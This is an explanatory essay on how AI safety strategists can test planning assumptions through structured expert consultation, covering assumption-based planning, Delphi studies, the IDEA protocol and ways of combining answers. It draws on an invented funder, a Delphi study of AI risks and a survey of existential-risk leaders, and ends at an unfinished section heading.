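# Expert Consultation as a Test of Strategic Assumptions in AI Safety

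## What is a strategic assumption, and why ask experts about it?

People who work to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe have to plan for events that nobody has yet seen. A funder choosing which research to pay for, or an adviser choosing which law to recommend, relies on beliefs about when powerful AI will arrive and how companies and governments will respond. Such a belief is a *strategic assumption* if a plan depends on it and the planners have not established that it is true. One way to examine these assumptions is *structured consultation*, which means asking chosen experts set questions, by a procedure fixed in advance, and recording the answers. Consultation can reveal hidden assumptions, objections and disagreements, but it cannot settle whether an assumption is true, since experts who all agree may all be wrong.

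An assumption is *load-bearing* if its failure would require the plan to change. The term comes from Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, but the test is older. In a report of the same title, written at the research institute RAND for the United States Army, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) counted an assumption as important only if its negation would lead to significant changes in an organisation's operations or plans. Army planners at the time assumed that the Army would fight alongside the forces of other nations, and had spent heavily on preparing for it. They also assumed that its long-range weapons would be effective. Only the assumption about weapons was load-bearing, because the Army would operate the same way if it had to fight alone on some occasion, whereas the failure of its weapons would threaten its whole way of operating.

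### An invented example

Suppose that a funder pays outside testers to look for dangerous capabilities in new AI models, such as the ability to help someone design a biological weapon. The funder is invented. It pays because it assumes that

1. the tests will detect danger in time,
2. companies will act on the results, and
3. governments will step in if companies do not.

Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, supports work of this kind. Berger and Oehlsen explain in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the projects it values, and partly funds, include tests for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" safety policies, under which a company commits in advance to a safeguard if its models reach a given capability.

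The three assumptions do not carry equal weight. Let *d* be the probability that the tests detect a danger in time, *c* the probability that the company acts once they have, and *g* the probability that a government steps in when the company has seen the result and done nothing. The plan then works with probability

*d* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *g*].

With made-up values of 0.7 for detection, 0.5 for the company and 0.4 for the government, the formula gives 0.49. Cutting the government's value by 0.3 lowers the total to about 0.39, cutting the company's by the same amount lowers it to about 0.36, and cutting detection's lowers it to 0.28. Detection matters most because companies and governments back each other up, while nothing in the plan backs up the tests. All three assumptions are still load-bearing, since a funder who learned that companies ignore test results, for example, would want to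 move money towards governments. The formula also depends on a premise the funder never listed, that acting is enough. A company can respond to an alarming result by adding a weak filter and releasing the model anyway.

### Four kinds of assumption

What an expert can add depends on the kind of assumption. Some assumptions are forecasts. Berger and Oehlsen recall that in 2016 their organisation saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, meaning systems able to drive changes at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution. An expert can give a *credence* (the probability a person gives to a claim) for such a forecast and explain the reasons for it. If the forecast is worded precisely enough, anyone can later check what happened. But one outcome is weak evidence of whether 10% was a good estimate, so judging a forecaster's reliability requires many forecasts.

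Causal claims, such as the funder's belief that its money will lead to earlier detection, are harder to check. Berger and Oehlsen quote a 2020 post by their colleague Luke Muehlhauser, who could not tell whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it, for instance by giving an advantage to states with lower safety standards. An expert can help by describing the mechanism, and can help even more by describing a rival mechanism that the planners missed. But without cases to compare, the expert can only argue from analogy about the size of the effect.

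The assumptions about companies and governments are also forecasts, but of actors who can react to the plan itself. A company might cut back its own testing, for example, because somebody else is now paying for tests. People who have worked inside a company or a ministry can say who makes the decision, what they would lose by it, and which promises bind them. People further away tend to assume that others would decide as they would themselves. Augier, Barrett and Mullen, writing in the journal The Strategy Bridge, warn that planners often credit others with their own objectives, "even though two groups rarely agree on what is rational". A safety researcher predicting how a chief executive will respond to a warning could make the same mistake.

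The funder's plan also rests on a value judgement that preventing the worst outcomes should be funded ahead of preventing smaller harms. Berger and Oehlsen explicitly state a similar priority. Expert agreement can't show that this judgement is correct, and technical knowledge gives nobody special authority over it. But experts can point out what follows from it and where it conflicts with the planners' other goals.

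In practice, one question can involve several kinds of assumption. Answering "What does the field of AI safety lack most?" takes a forecast, a causal claim and a value judgement, and two people may give opposite answers while differing on only one of them. Claims about the present can also mislead, because they look like facts. Dewar and colleagues treat "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" as a judgement, since analysts arrived at the number by indirect measurement. The claim "This model cannot help anyone design a pathogen" is likewise a judgement.

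### Why AI safety leans on consultation

In most fields, planners would rather test a premise than ask about it. AI safety offers fewer chances to test. The outcomes that matter most come late, and success is hard to recognise because, if the funder's plan works, no catastrophe happens, just as none would happen if there had never been a danger. Nobody can run the same decade both with and without the tests to compare the results. Dewar and colleagues similarly concede that following a single plan over time proves nothing about their own planning method unless a competing plan runs in parallel. In *Creating the manager's plan book*, Mason, Mitroff and Barabba (1980) make the same concession about all "ill-structured" problems, where even the definition of the problem is in dispute.

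Much of the reasoning is also unpublished. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a report on 17 interviews with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, gives as one motive for the project that many of the field's strategic ideas exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at laboratories and shared offices. Someone who read only the published papers would miss these ideas and misjudge how far the field agrees. The interviewer found more opposition to standard views than expected.

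Some strategic assumptions can be checked directly, and a direct check is better evidence than an expert's opinion. For example, researchers can train a known dangerous skill into a model and see whether testers find it, and anyone can look up what companies did after earlier warnings. Expert consultation helps strategists decide which checks would be worth the money, and they have to rely on it more where no check exists.

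A few of the people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* disliked the exercise because they thought people in AI safety already spend too much time on theories of how their work will have an impact. That may well be right for a researcher with a promising experiment to run. The argument is less persuasive for a funder, who has to choose between grants and will rely on some theory to do so, even if it isn't written down.

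### Assumption surfacing and testing

Business scholars met the same difficulty in company planning decades earlier. Mason (1969), in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*, proposed that a good planning technique should expose a plan's assumptions so that managers can reconsider them, and should suggest better ones. He judged that existing techniques often did neither, and he tried a debate-based alternative in a field study of planning at a company called RMK Abrasives. Mitroff and Emshoff (1979), in *On Strategic Assumption-Making*, then argued that methods for ill-structured problems should centre on conflict. This work led to *strategic assumption surfacing and testing*, which Mason and Mitroff set out in their 1981 book *Challenging Strategic Planning Assumptions*.

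*Strategic Assumptions Surfacing and Testing*, a guide from the University of Cambridge's Institute for Manufacturing, describes the method in five phases. The organisers first form groups of six to eight people who should get on well with each other, while the groups should differ as much as possible in knowledge and outlook. Each group then meets alone and lists the assumptions behind its view of the issue. Kilmann's *Assumptional Analysis*, which describes a closely related method, explains that a group can find these assumptions by listing everyone with a stake in the plan and writing down what would have to be true of each for the plan to be right, however ridiculous it looks. For the invented funder, the entry under "company executives" might be "will delay a profitable product because of a test result".

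In the third phase, the group drops any assumption whose opposite, if true, would have no significant bearing on the issue. The members rate the rest for importance and certainty and plot them on a grid. Assumptions that are both important and certain become the "bedrock" of the policy. Those that are important but uncertain may need research. Kilmann calls this corner of the grid the "critical region" and remarks that people arguing for a plan prefer to keep it hidden.

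The groups then come together, and each presents its grid. Until every group has spoken, the others may ask only clarifying questions. After that, participants may challenge any of the assumptions. In the final phase, they try to reword the contested assumptions until they can agree. If they can't agree on an assumption, they add it to a list of issues to investigate, noting what is known and who will find out the rest.

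Kilmann describes a nine-hour workshop where this worked well. He divided twenty specialists in organisational change into three groups by field: human resources, organisational design, and organisational development, which deals with culture and relationships at work. Each group listed what its own approach took for granted. When six of the specialists compared the lists, they found that people in each field assumed the other two fields had already done their work. Kilmann says he has no scientific results from the day, so the workshop illustrates the method but doesn't test it. It is easy to imagine the same pattern in AI safety, where testers might assume that someone in government is preparing to use their results, and officials might assume that the tests are reliable.

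A weakness of the method is that its certainty rating records how sure the group feels, so a false premise that everyone in the room shares is classed as bedrock. Bringing in groups with different outlooks gives some protection, if the organisers can find people whose views really differ.

### Assumption-based planning

The RAND method starts from a finished plan and works backwards. Dewar and colleagues developed it for an exercise called Army 21, in which the Army looked up to 30 years ahead. Planners had previously extrapolated current trends to a most likely future and planned for that, but with the Soviet Union collapsing, no single future was very likely.

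They describe five steps. Planners identify the load-bearing assumptions, then pick out the *vulnerable* ones, which would fail if some plausible, though not necessarily probable, event occurred within the planning period. For each vulnerable assumption, the planners define *signposts*, events or thresholds that clearly indicate a change in its vulnerability; *shaping actions*, which help make the assumption hold (or fail, if failure would be welcome); and *hedging actions*, which prepare the organisation for its failure. Our funder could shape the assumption about companies by giving them access to its testers only if they promise in writing to act on the results. It could hedge by training government inspectors before any company has ignored a warning.

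Finding the assumptions was slow work. For Army 21, the RAND team read the Army's draft operating concept, interviewed the officers who had written it, and agreed with them on 23 assumptions. The documents stated 15 of these, and the team inferred the other eight from choices that made sense only if the assumption held. For example, a stress on attack over defence implies something about the enemy, but a promise to train excellent soldiers implies very little, because every army wants them. To collect events that might break the assumptions, the team surveyed a panel of experts anonymously over several rounds, a method called a Delphi study. Dewar later suggested looking for missing assumptions by showing the list to a newcomer and saying that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of.

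Good signposts proved hard to write. One Army assumption was that the United States would keep acting as the world's policeman. A natural sign that this assumption was failing would be the United Nations taking over the role, but participants in a workshop could not name one incident that would settle whether it had. Even a run of United Nations interventions would have been ambiguous. The funder faces the same difficulty, because a company that releases a model after a worrying test may have ignored the result or quietly fixed the problem.

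Evidence that the method works comes mostly from its developers. Dewar and colleagues propose judging it by whether planners find it useful. Dewar admits that prevented surprises are hard to count, and offers cases instead. In late 2000 his team told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that the company's plans appeared to assume an endless boom. He was taken aback but then agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished considering it.

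### Does organised disagreement improve decisions?

Mason and Mitroff's method rests on the idea that the best way to test an assumption is to oppose it. Experimenters have compared ways to do this. In *devil's advocacy*, one side attacks a proposal without having to offer its own. In *dialectical inquiry*, two sides argue for opposing plans based on opposing assumptions, then look for a synthesis. Experimenters usually compare these methods with a *consensus* group, which talks until its members agree, or with an expert's recommendation that nobody challenges.

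Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, report that earlier research had found better decisions in groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry, two forms of conflict, than in consensus groups. Their own data suggest why, since groups using either technique produced significantly better recommendations, and better assumptions, than their average member did alone, while consensus groups did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, also read past research as showing that both techniques improve on expert advice without conflict.

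The evidence is more mixed than those summaries imply. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, an experiment on strategies for a company described in a written case, begins by noting that earlier results conflicted. Schweiger and Finger (1984) found equivocal evidence on which technique is better. They also noticed that the order in which participants received material might affect the outcome, which raised doubts about how experimenters had set up the two methods. Conflict also has costs. *Distinguishing the effects of functional and dysfunctional conflict on strategic decision making* (1996), a study of two samples of top management teams, found that conflict had contradictory effects on the quality of decisions, on consensus, and on how far members accepted the result.

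Organising some opposition therefore looks wiser than letting a group talk its way to agreement, and the choice between dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy matters less. It is uncertain how far this applies to AI safety. Doing better than the average group member is a modest achievement. Even when Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, recruited middle managers with experience of strategic planning, they studied them in a laboratory, where a recommendation can be well argued without ever being tested in practice.

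### Whom to ask

The choice of participants matters as much as how they argue. Dewar and colleagues found that knowledge of the organisation was crucial for naming its assumptions, but that outsiders were almost better at naming events that could invalidate those assumptions. For a plan like the invented funder's, three groups have the relevant knowledge.

AI safety researchers are best placed to judge what a given test would miss and how long a capability could go unnoticed. Policy advisers should know which agency has the power to stop a release, how long it would need, and what evidence would persuade a minister. Funders know the plan from the inside. They can say what else the money could do and what they would change if an assumption proved false, which shows whether the plan depends on that assumption. They also see shortages across many projects at once. Berger and Oehlsen, for example,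 describe a severe bottleneck of talent and infrastructure in the field, although a funder that has spent years paying to relieve a shortage has some stake in its being real.

None of these groups is well placed to judge the assumption about companies. Some safety researchers work at AI companies and hear how decisions are made, but few of them, and hardly any advisers or funders, decide whether a product ships. Unless a consultation includes the people who do, its answers about this assumption will be informed guesses.

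## How does a structured consultation work?

The funder in the earlier example assumes that companies will act when outside testers find a dangerous capability. To put that assumption to experts, the organisers of a consultation usually take seven steps. They

1. state the assumption so that it could be false,
2. turn it into questions,
3. choose a panel,
4. collect private answers with reasons,
5. show the panel its own answers,
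6. let people revise, and
7. report the disagreement that remains.

Each of the seven steps guards against a particular error. Few consultations include them all, so a reader can identify the steps the organisers left out and look for the corresponding errors.

### The seven steps

The assumption "Companies will act on test results" is hard to deny because almost any response counts as acting. Ten experts could all accept it while picturing ten different responses. The organisers might rewrite it as "If an outside tester tells a company in writing, before release, that a model exceeds a danger threshold in the company's own safety policy, the company will hold the model back until the tester confirms a fix." This version is specific enough for an expert to disagree with. It is also narrower, since it leaves out companies that have no such threshold, so the organisers should check with the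 funder that its plan depends on the narrower version.

The organisers then write the questions. They might ask separately how likely the company is to hold the model back, what would lead it to release the model anyway, and what the funder should do differently if the chance of it holding the model back were only 10%. Each question should cover one thing, because people given two questions in one will answer whichever they prefer. The main danger is that experts interpret the same words differently. Organisers can catch some of this by asking a few people to answer a draft aloud and explain how they understand each question. They also have to watch for *anchoring*, in which people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen. For example, asking "Is it more than 80% likely?" pulls answers towards 80%.

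Organisers should write down who qualifies for the panel before they approach anyone, and count how many people they invite and how many reply. Otherwise they can drift towards people they know, who tend to share their assumptions. A small, varied panel is enough to find a missing premise, because one good objection can reveal it. To learn how common a view is among AI safety researchers, organisers need a large sample from a nearly complete list of them.

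Experts then answer privately, before they hear from each other. In a meeting, people defer to whoever has the most status, and the first number anyone mentions anchors the rest. The experts also give reasons, because identical numbers can come from different beliefs. Suppose two advisers each give a 30% chance that the company will hold its model back. One thinks executives will doubt the test, while the other thinks they will believe it but fear that a competitor will release first. The funder could address the first concern by paying for more convincing tests, but these would do little about the second.

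Showing the panel its own answers compensates for each expert's partial knowledge. For example, only one of them may have read a contract that obliges the company to wait. But this step also reintroduces anchoring, because the experts now see what everyone else thinks. Organisers can reduce anchoring by showing the full spread of answers, with reasons but without names, instead of a single average.

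Allowing experts to revise their answers lets them correct early mistakes, and anonymity makes those mistakes easier to admit. Experts may revise because they heard a good argument, because they had misread the question, or because they dislike being alone in their view. Organisers cannot tell these reasons apart unless they ask for an explanation.

Finally, the organisers report how far the panel still disagrees, because an average of 50% can come from a panel where everyone is unsure or from one where half the members say 5% and the other half say 95%. The organisers should also report who dropped out. If people with unusual views get tired of defending them and leave, the remaining answers will move closer together even though nobody has changed their mind.

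### Five ways to consult experts

Some methods leave out steps on purpose, usually to save time or to reach more people.

| Method | What experts see of each other's answers | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-structured interviews | Nothing | Finding premises and objections that nobody had listed | Answers are hard to count |
| One-round survey | Nothing | Learning how views vary across a large group | Nobody can correct a misreading or reply to an argument |
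| Delphi study | Anonymous answers and reasons, over several rounds | Estimates from experts who cannot meet or who differ in rank | Pressure to move towards the middle |
| Policy Delphi | Anonymous positions and the arguments for them | Mapping the options and objections in a policy dispute | Produces no single estimate |
| IDEA protocol | Anonymous answers, followed by a discussion | Estimating probabilities or quantities with a small panel | Takes a skilled facilitator and a lot of time |

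In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer brings a list of questions but can follow up on an unexpected answer. That freedom makes the answers hard to count. If five of 17 people bring up company secrecy, the other 12 may think it unimportant or may not have thought of it. A survey can settle this by asking everyone about it, so it often makes sense to interview a few people first and base the survey on their answers.

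#### Delphi studies

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s to draw on a group's knowledge without holding a meeting. According to Hsu and Sandford's *The Delphi Technique*, its first notable use was a Cold War project for the United States Air Force. In one experiment, Dalkey and Helmer gave experts a series of questionnaires, with feedback on the group's opinions in between, to reach the most reliable consensus they could (*An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, 1963). The experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American munitions production by a given amount, and their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000.

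Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, lists three basic features of the method. The organisers never attribute an opinion to a named person, they feed answers back between rounds (usually as a statistical summary), and they express the group's opinion as a statistic. He reports that answers usually move closer together with each round. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes a version with four questionnaires. After each round, the organisers find the range containing the middle half of the answers and invite anyone whose answer falls outside it to defend or re-evaluate that answer.

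Both reactions are useful when the outlier knows something the others don't. But this rule requires only dissenters to explain their answers, and an outlier who is short of time can avoid doing so by moving into the middle. Convergence may then reflect the extra work of disagreeing. In *Delphi Assessment*, a review that RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, though it might have some value as an informal exercise for stimulating ideas. He also pointed to evidence that the opinions of experts and laypeople were often indistinguishable.

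Later evidence is more favourable to Delphi. Rowe and Wright, in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001), tallied experiments that compared Delphi groups with the average answer of people who never saw each other's answers. The Delphi groups were more accurate in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and equally accurate in two. However, those experiments mostly used simplified versions of the method. Rowe and Wright explain that organisers usually write the first round's questions themselves instead of letting the panel raise the issues, seldom repeat the questions more than once or twice, and often collect a single number without asking people with extreme estimates to justify them. They warn that these shortcuts, which are especially common in laboratories, limit how far the results apply elsewhere. The shortcuts probably make Delphi less accurate, because people learn little from exchanging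 numbers without reasons. A funder asking whether a company would delay a profitable model, for example, would mostly want the experts' reasons.

#### Policy Delphi

The information scientist Murray Turoff proposed the Policy Delphi in 1970 for questions where experts disagree about what should happen as well as what will. The organisers recruit people from opposing sides and ask them to list the options. The panel then rates each option, for instance on how desirable and feasible it is. If everyone finds an option desirable but half the panel finds it infeasible, the organisers need more evidence about feasibility. Such evidence would not help when half the panel opposes an option that everyone finds feasible, because that disagreement is about values.

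In later rounds, the organisers ask participants to explain their reasoning on the questions where they disagree most. The aim is to bring out the best case for each position, and Turoff meant the result to inform a decision-maker without making the decision. The method therefore suits a question such as whether governments should license the largest AI models, but it would be a poor way to estimate how many models a licensing office could inspect in a year.

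#### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming et al., 2018) explains the protocol for ecologists and conservation managers. Experts first research the question and answer it privately. For a quantity such as the number of weeks a test takes, they give their lowest plausible value, highest plausible value and best guess, then say how confident they are that the truth lies between the two extremes. Asking for the extremes first makes people think about how they could be wrong before they settle on a best guess.

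The facilitator then shows everyone the anonymous answers and leads a discussion. Members compare evidence and check whether they understood the question the same way, but they don't try to agree. Each person then gives a second private answer, and the facilitator combines the second answers mathematically.

Misreadings are much easier to catch in the discussion than in a questionnaire. If one expert takes "hold the model back" to include releasing it to business customers only, the misunderstanding will probably come out within minutes. However, status matters again during the discussion. The private second answer limits its influence but doesn't remove it, because a participant who has just heard a famous researcher dismiss an idea will still remember that when answering alone.

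### An example with 272 experts

In June 2026, researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland published a large Delphi study of AI risks. According to MIT's summary for a general audience, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they asked 272 experts which of 24 risks were most severe, who was most vulnerable to them, and who was most responsible for addressing them.

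#### How the researchers ran it

The researchers recruited participants in four ways. They emailed people from a database they had compiled from conference attendees, authors and referrals; asked participants to nominate colleagues; opened a public form where anyone could volunteer; and approached people through professional networks. To qualify, participants needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

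Only the first two channels have a record of who was invited. The researchers invited 826 people through them, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. If all 163 are among the 272, the other 109 came through channels where the number of people who saw the invitation and ignored it is unknown. Few participants had inside knowledge of companies or governments. Of the 227 who gave their type of employer, nine worked at a frontier AI company, 12 in government and 102 at universities.

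In September 2025, participants gave their first ratings and could add reasons. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios, "business as usual", in which nobody adds new protections against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which companies and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. They also rated vulnerability and responsibility on five-point scales. In October, they saw how the panel had answered, along with anonymous comments, and could revise their ratings, which they could do again in November. In total, 214 people (79%) completed all three rounds.

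Participants rated only the risks they considered themselves knowledgeable about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. This restriction did not apply when they named their overall concerns.

The supplementary files include definitions, charts and dozens of comments, but they do not compare the ratings by round, so they do not show how far the answers moved overall. The comments show that some participants changed their minds. One moved schools and universities from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable to failures among interacting AI systems after reading what others had written. Another, rating the harm from overreliance on AI, wrote "I stand by my prior estimates". Such comments are not enough to tell how much the second and third rounds achieved. The survey software also filled in people's earlier answers, which saved effort but made it unclear whether someone who left a rating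 unchanged had considered the arguments and rejected them or had clicked through a long questionnaire.

The feedback included AI-written summaries of the comments, with the original comments underneath. This is practical when hundreds of people comment, but participants who read only the summaries relied on the AI system to select the important arguments.

#### What the experts answered

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% average probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. MIT lists the five with the most severe expected harm as dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics (a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to get ahead), weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. With pragmatic mitigations, the averages for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks fell by about ten percentage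 points, to 12% each. Environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation also stayed above 10%, and no risk fell below 5%.

The experts considered AI users and the general public most vulnerable. They assigned most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies.

For these vulnerability and responsibility ratings, the researchers defined consensus as at least 90% of answers lying within one point of the median and more than 60% lying exactly on it. (The supplement gives the second figure as 50%.) The panel met this demanding rule mostly for extreme ratings. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". The researchers set no consensus rule for severity, for which they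 collected whole probability distributions.

All 272 participants chose the three risks that worried them most, and no risk came close to a majority. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth for worry but twentieth for severity, so asking people which risks worry them most is a poor substitute for asking how severe they expect each risk to be.

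#### Did they all answer the same question?

The study's probabilities of catastrophe depend on what participants took "catastrophic" to mean. The researchers' examples included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, and the global collapse of democracy. They had tested the scale on six experts who thought aloud as they answered, and had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some AI risks already caused more damage than that each year.

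Some participants nevertheless seem to have spread the $100 billion over the five years and treated $20 billion a year as the threshold. One argued that financial scams using AI had already passed it. Another pointed out that a million software engineers who each lost a $100,000 salary for one year would together lose $100 billion, which would count as a catastrophe even in a future that turned out well for almost everyone. A third wondered whether to count all harm involving AI or only harm that would not have happened without it. A participant who gave a catastrophe a probability of 60% may therefore have been expecting ordinary fraud to continue, while one who gave 2% may have been picturing a pandemic or a war, even if the two agreed completely about the future.

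The second step should prevent this error, which remained after a pilot test and two rounds of feedback. The direction of the change between the two scenarios is still informative, because the same people used the same scale for both. But a policy adviser should hesitate before telling a minister that experts see a 10% chance of a million deaths from each of 18 risks.

The responsibility question had a similar problem, because it asked for a single rating of responsibility, which the researchers defined as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence. One participant rated governance actors "minimally responsible" for addressing AI-enabled fraud, and compared blaming them for AI risks to blaming judges for crimes. Another, writing about systems that work better for some groups than for others, raised their rating to "highly responsible" because only governance actors can set binding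 rules. Both could be right, since the first was thinking about who causes the harm and the second about who has the power to prevent it. The researchers acknowledge that they did not separate who could act from who should act.

Deciding how to describe "pragmatic mitigations" was harder. Organisers often have to choose between anchoring participants' answers and leaving them to guess what a term means. Here they kept the description vague on purpose, because a specific figure, such as a percentage of national income, might have anchored the answers. They accepted that participants may have imagined quite different policies as a result.

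#### What the study leaves open

The most important gap for the invented funder is that the researchers did not ask which mitigations would work. The panel's average probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities may drop by ten percentage points assuming sensible but unspecified mitigation efforts, but nobody on the panel said whether outside testing would account for any of that drop. The researchers suggest a separate Delphi study on how effective and practical different mitigations are.

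They also list several reasons to treat the probabilities with caution. Their participants were specialists in AI risk with no known record of accurate forecasting. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be more worried than other experts, and people who rate only the risks they specialize in may be more worried about those risks than about others. Environmental harm, for instance, is one of the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations, and only 34 participants claimed expertise in it. Most participants (79%) were from Europe or North America.

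The researchers' account of the remaining disagreement is more useful to a planner than any of the averages. They judge that the disputes about vulnerability are mostly about facts, which better evidence could resolve, while those about responsibility are mostly about values. The experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophe is, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment (AI systems acting against human goals).

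### Combining the answers

An organiser who wants one number from a panel has to choose a formula for combining the answers, and this choice can matter more than another round of questions. Suppose three experts put the probability that companies will ignore a serious test result at 2%, 10% and 60%. The *mean* is 24%, while the *median*, or middle answer, is 10%.

Another option is the *geometric mean of odds*. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so the experts' odds are about 0.0204, 0.111 and 1.5. The organiser multiplies these together and takes the cube root, because there are three experts, to get combined odds of about 0.150. The organiser then divides the combined odds by one plus the combined odds (0.150 ÷ 1.150) to get a probability of about 13%.

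The mean is the right choice if the organiser believes that one of the experts has the correct view but has no idea which one. High answers affect it strongly. If the third expert says 90% instead of 60%, the mean rises to 34% and the geometric mean of odds to about 21%, while the median stays at 10%. Since the median doesn't depend on how far away the extremes are, one eccentric or careless participant can't easily distort it. For the same reason, an extreme answer has little effect on the median even when it comes from the only panellist who has seen a company bury a test result.

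The geometric mean of odds gives the same result whether experts update on new evidence before or after the organiser combines their answers. If a leaked memo doubles the odds that companies will ignore test results, and all three experts accept this, the organiser gets 23% either way. With the ordinary mean, the organiser gets 32% if the experts update first and 39% if the organiser combines first. The drawback of the geometric mean is that it is sensitive to very small probabilities. If the first expert says 0.02% instead of 2%, it falls from its original 13% to about 3%, while the ordinary mean hardly changes. A single answer of zero makes the result zero, regardless of the other answers. People are bad at telling 0.02% from 2%, so an organiser who uses this formula should ask anyone who gives a tiny number how they arrived at it.

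The probabilities of catastrophic outcomes in the study of 272 experts are means. If eight people out of ten said 2% and the other two said 60%, the mean would be about 14%, and a journalist could truthfully report that experts see a risk above 10% even though most of them said 2%. Since the participants disagreed most about catastrophic outcomes, a few high answers may have raised the mean in a similar way for some of the 24 risks. Organisers can avoid the problem by publishing the individual answers, with names removed, next to whichever summary they prefer.

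These formulas all give each expert the same influence. They also treat the experts as independent sources, although three people who based their opinions on the same few papers may together know little more than one of them.

#### Weighting experts by performance

A consultation can give more weight to experts who have shown better judgement. Helmer-Hirschberg mentioned weighting opinions differently as a refinement of Delphi. The best-known way to set the weights comes from Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology and described his "classical model" in the 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*.

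In Cooke's method, experts answer the real questions along with test questions from the same field, to which the analysts know the answers or soon will. For each question, an expert typically gives a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that the true value should fall between the low and high ones 90% of the time. With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges will contain the true value about 18 times, while an overconfident expert's might contain it only eight times. Since anyone can contain the true value by giving very wide ranges, the analysts also score experts on how narrow their ranges are. They multiply the calibration and narrowness scores to get each expert's weight, which can be zero for experts with very poor calibration. If the three experts above had weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, for example, their combined answer would be 11% instead of 24%.

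The evidence for this approach is fairly good. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 when judged on the same test questions used to set the weights. That comparison favours performance weights, as Robert Clemen had pointed out in 2008, so Colson and Cooke also set the weights using 80% of the test questions and judged the results on the remaining 20%. Performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke was assessing his own method, but a margin that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

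The comparison covers only test questions, because the true answers to most of the clients' own questions never became known. Relying on a panel therefore means assuming that its skill on the test questions carries over to the clients' questions. That is plausible when engineers who were tested on similar valves estimate how fast a valve corrodes. For AI safety strategy, organisers could write test questions about how many developers published a safety policy by a certain date, or how long past models were tested before release. An expert who answers those well has followed the industry closely. It is much less certain that the same expert can predict what a chief executive will do when faced with an alarming test result and a competitor about to release, and there are very few past cases on which to test this.

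## What do AI safety leaders and researchers say when asked about their own strategy?

People in AI safety have asked one another about strategy several times since 2023, mostly in one-round surveys and interviews. One recent survey covered attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, which the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders of work on *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of its members work on AI safety.) In February 2026, before the Summit met, its organisers asked attendees how large the risk is, when powerful AI would arrive, and where the field should put its resources.

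The organisers published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to publication. They acknowledge that leaving out everyone else introduces a bias, in addition to the bias from choosing whom to invite. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote most of the summary of results, and the organisers say they checked all its claims and found no errors.

### How much risk, and how soon?

Respondents' median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the estimates lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people said 70% or more.

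Respondents understood "disempowerment" in different ways, as happened with "catastrophic" in the study of 272 experts. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which in their view need not make the future bad. Another did not count it as disempowerment if humanity deliberately hands over to AI successors that keep many of its values. A third wondered how much control most people have over their own lives even today. Respondents who gave the same estimate of 25% could therefore have had very different futures in mind, not all of them worth preventing.

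For the timeline question, the organisers defined *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as an AI system, or a collection of systems, that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. A role counts if machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people, even if no employer has bought them. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, and answers ranged from 2027 to 2045. Of the 59 respondents, 22% put the chance at 50% or higher by 2030, and 73% did so by 2035. In an optional question, 48 respondents also estimated when the chance would reach 25%, and their median answer was 2030.

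Some respondents gave later dates because the definition includes manual work. One would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer-based jobs alone, because robots seemed the slowest part. The dates are therefore likely to be somewhat late for planners worried about AI that can do research or run cyberattacks.

These dates matter for plans that take years. Suppose a funder pays for a doctorate from 2026 to 2031. About a fifth of the respondents thought AGI was at least as likely as not to exist before that student graduates, and most of the others expected it within a few years afterwards. Under those forecasts, the funder would do better to retrain people who already have experience, but the doctorate would be a sensible grant if the respondent who answered 2045 is right.

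### Where should the effort go?

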